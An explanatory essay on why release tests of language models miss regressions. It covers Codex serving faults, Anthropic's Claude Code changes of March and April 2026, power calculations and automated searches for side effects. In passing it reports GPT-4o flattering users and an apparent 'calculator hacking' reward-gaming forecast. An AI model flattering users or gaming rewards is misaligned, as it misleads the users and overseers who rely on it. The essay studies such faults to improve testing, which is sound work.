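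*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar investigation by the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users had complained that Codex was getting worse, but the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of it. When the team tested each type of hardware separately, it found slight problems with some older machines, which it removed. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected session had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points.

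The tests that detect any change in a model from a few tokens are also good for finding serving faults. After a change to servers or compilers, the model should behave as before, so a clear difference is a reason to investigate. The developer has to allow for small numerical differences between types of hardware.

Some serving faults make a component reliably give a wrong result for a known input, and a single automatic comparison will catch these without a statistical test. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn on the "apparent absence of unit tests", which check one component against a known correct answer. Hearn observed that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs.

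### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that executives first attributed this to deliberate changes the company had announced. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models.

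On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much faster replies on most tasks. Anthropic judged the faster replies worth the slightly worse results, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had already detected the drop in quality, so a larger sample would only have measured it more precisely.

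A change on March 26 was meant to save time by deleting the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted reasoning on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

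This bug appears only after a pause of over an hour, so a test that runs every session without a break cannot trigger it, even with a million sessions. A small test would be enough if it included realistic pauses. If 1 session in 20 has a pause that long, then 59 randomly chosen sessions, replayed with their pauses, have a 95% chance of including at least one. The bug would then affect every turn after the pause.

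Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single retrospective trial, but it suggests that code review can find faults that appear in conditions a behavioural test omits.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. In a later investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

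Anthropic does not give the size of any of these evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the original set was too small or lacked the kind of task that suffered. A typical benchmark could easily miss a drop of 3 percentage points. With 500 tasks, and results that differ between the two versions on 12% of them (the median in Singh's comparisons of compressed models), a paired test would detect the drop only about 60% of the time. Even if the observed scores were equal, the data would be compatible with a true loss of up to 2.5 points. Anthropic released the change because the tests had found no regression, which is an example of the no-detected-harm rule.

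The later result could also be partly due to chance. A developer who tries many instructions on many evaluations will sometimes see a drop when there is no real effect. A similar drop in two models makes this less likely. Anthropic was still right to act on the result, because removing one line had little downside.

### Five causes and a check for each

These cases, together with the rise in extremist content that Williams and colleagues measured, illustrate five different causes.

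| Cause | Example | Would a larger sample of the same kind have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | A rise in extremist content from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies | Yes |
| Wrong prompts or conditions | Claude Code's forgetfulness after a long pause | No |
| No measure for the behaviour | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | No |
| Noisy or averaged score | Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Only a huge sample of production traffic |
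| Warning overruled | Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | No |

The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code most closely resembles the cases where a warning was overruled, although here the warning came from a measurement rather than a tester's impression.

The developer can check whether a test has too few samples by calculating its power before running it. An exact test needs about 400,000 replies from each version to have 80% power to detect the rise in extremist content. The developer can also replace a few of the candidate's replies with known harmful ones, at the lowest rate that would matter, and run the whole analysis. The share of repeated trials that raise an alarm estimates the test's power, including any loss from the grader's mistakes.

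None of the postmortems describes a fault that escaped only because the sample was too small, but this doesn't show that such faults are uncommon. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that run language models, points out that failures that no standard health check detects rarely enter incident records, because nobody notices them. A behaviour that rises from 1 to 20 cases per million replies could stay out of the public record for the same reason.

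Developers can use production logs to check whether a test uses the wrong prompts. They list the conditions in which people use the model, such as long sessions, pauses, file attachments, and different tools and types of hardware, then find the share of test cases that include each one. Developers also need to compare the test environment with the real product, since most of the error in the forecast for calculator hacking came from differences between the simulation and the product. Anthropic and the Codex team both responded to their failures by having more staff use the same version of the software as customers.

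Missing tests are easiest to find when the developer has written down how the model should behave. OpenAI would have found that it had no test for sycophancy if it had compared each rule in its Model Spec with its list of release tests. A developer can also instruct the candidate model to misbehave, for example by flattering every user, and check whether any test score gets worse. If none does, the tests cannot detect that behaviour.

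No written rule covers every possible change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI discovered the increase because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

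The habit was mostly harmless. Comparing word frequencies between the two versions could have revealed it before release. If "goblin" had appeared in 1 reply in 10,000 before the rise, and the developer compared 50,000 different words while allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm, detecting the increase would have taken about 380,000 replies from each version. This comparison needs no grader, but it detects only changes that affect how often particular words appear.

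The simplest check for a noisy score is to run the unchanged model more than once, as Kaplan did. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports ten runs of one model on the same 150 mathematics problems, with accuracy ranging from 81.3% to 86.0%. Scores differed by at least 3 points in 10 of the 45 pairs of runs. If the runs in each pair were compared in random order, the second score would be the lower one half the time, so a developer who treated any fall of at least 3 points as a regression would raise a false alarm in about 11% of comparisons.

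A paired test on the individual problems raised no false alarms in Arnob's experiment. But with only 150 problems, the test would detect a real loss of 3 points less than 30% of the time if results differed on 12% of problems. The developer also needs separate scores for each group of servers, users or tasks, because an average can hide both a fault concentrated in one group and opposite changes that cancel out.

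If an expert says the candidate feels off but can't explain why, the developer can test that vague warning so it isn't lost. A colleague can show the expert 20 pairs of replies, one from each version, in random order and without labels, and ask which reply in each pair has the problem. An expert who was only guessing would pick the candidate's reply at least 15 times in about 2% of such tests, while one who could identify it 80% of the time would do so in about 80% of them. A high score shows that the expert has noticed a real difference, and the developer can then study the chosen replies and write instructions for grading the problem.

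Someone must also have the authority to stop the release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block launches because of qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good. Such a commitment is most useful if the developer decides in advance who can raise a blocking warning and what evidence would resolve it.

### Automated searches for unexpected differences

Language models can look for changes that nobody has thought to measure. The method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* searches each topic separately. It proposes a difference based on about 20 pairs of replies, then tests it on new replies.

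The method found large differences reliably. In a test with 36 deliberately added personas, such as a supporter of gun rights, it identified the persona in every run, though only from about 65% of topics on average. The model seldom expressed one persona, an opponent of LGBTQ rights, and the method identified it from only 10% of topics.

It also found a side effect of altering ten facts in a Llama model. The new answer to one of them was Tirana, the capital of Albania. The altered model often drifted into unrelated content about Albania or the Soviet Union, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of personality traits missed this because its yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

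The search costs about $0.09 per proposed difference, excluding the cost of generating the replies, so covering 200 topics would cost about $18. The search might well have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o if the prompts had included people asking for personal advice or describing their plans.

Rare changes are much harder to find because they must first appear among the 20 pairs. If the baseline never shows a behaviour and the candidate shows it at rate $r$, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 candidate replies is $1-(1-r)^{20}$. One odd reply may look like an accident, so the table also gives the chance that the behaviour appears at least three times.

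| Candidate's behaviour rate | At least one case in 20 replies | At least three cases in 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 32% |
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | about 1 in 900 million |

Searching 200 topics, with a batch of 20 replies for each, raises the number of candidate replies to 4,000. A behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 replies then has about a 33% chance of appearing at least once, but it would still be a single odd reply in one batch.

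A correct description of a rare behaviour would also fail the second step. The study scores each description by its AUROC, here the chance that a random reply from one version scores higher than one from the other (0.5 for guessing). If a description fits a share $r$ of the candidate's replies and the scores for all other replies are noise, the result is

$$0.5 + \frac{r}{2}.$$

The study used at most 400 new replies to test each description, 200 of them from the candidate. With that many replies and a threshold strict enough to allow for 135 descriptions, the result must reach about 0.598, which means the behaviour must appear in about 20% of the candidate's replies. Even if all the other replies had identical scores, the behaviour would have to appear in about 12 of the candidate's 200 replies, or 6%. A fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 replies has a 2% chance of appearing at all in those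 200.

A fault that is rare overall may still be common within one topic. If the updated model gives dangerous advice in half of its replies about one particular medicine, 20 pairs on that medicine will almost certainly show it. The search can therefore find a concentrated fault, but only if the prompts cover that topic. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no differences with prompts about personality, but about ten with prompts that asked the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Most of these differences were incomplete or inaccurate answers.

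For faults spread thinly across topics, a developer could use Goodfire's method to make an amplified version of the candidate and run the search on that. If amplification raises a behaviour's rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, a batch of 100 pairs has about a 65% chance of containing at least three cases. The developer would still have to confirm the behaviour in the unamplified candidate.
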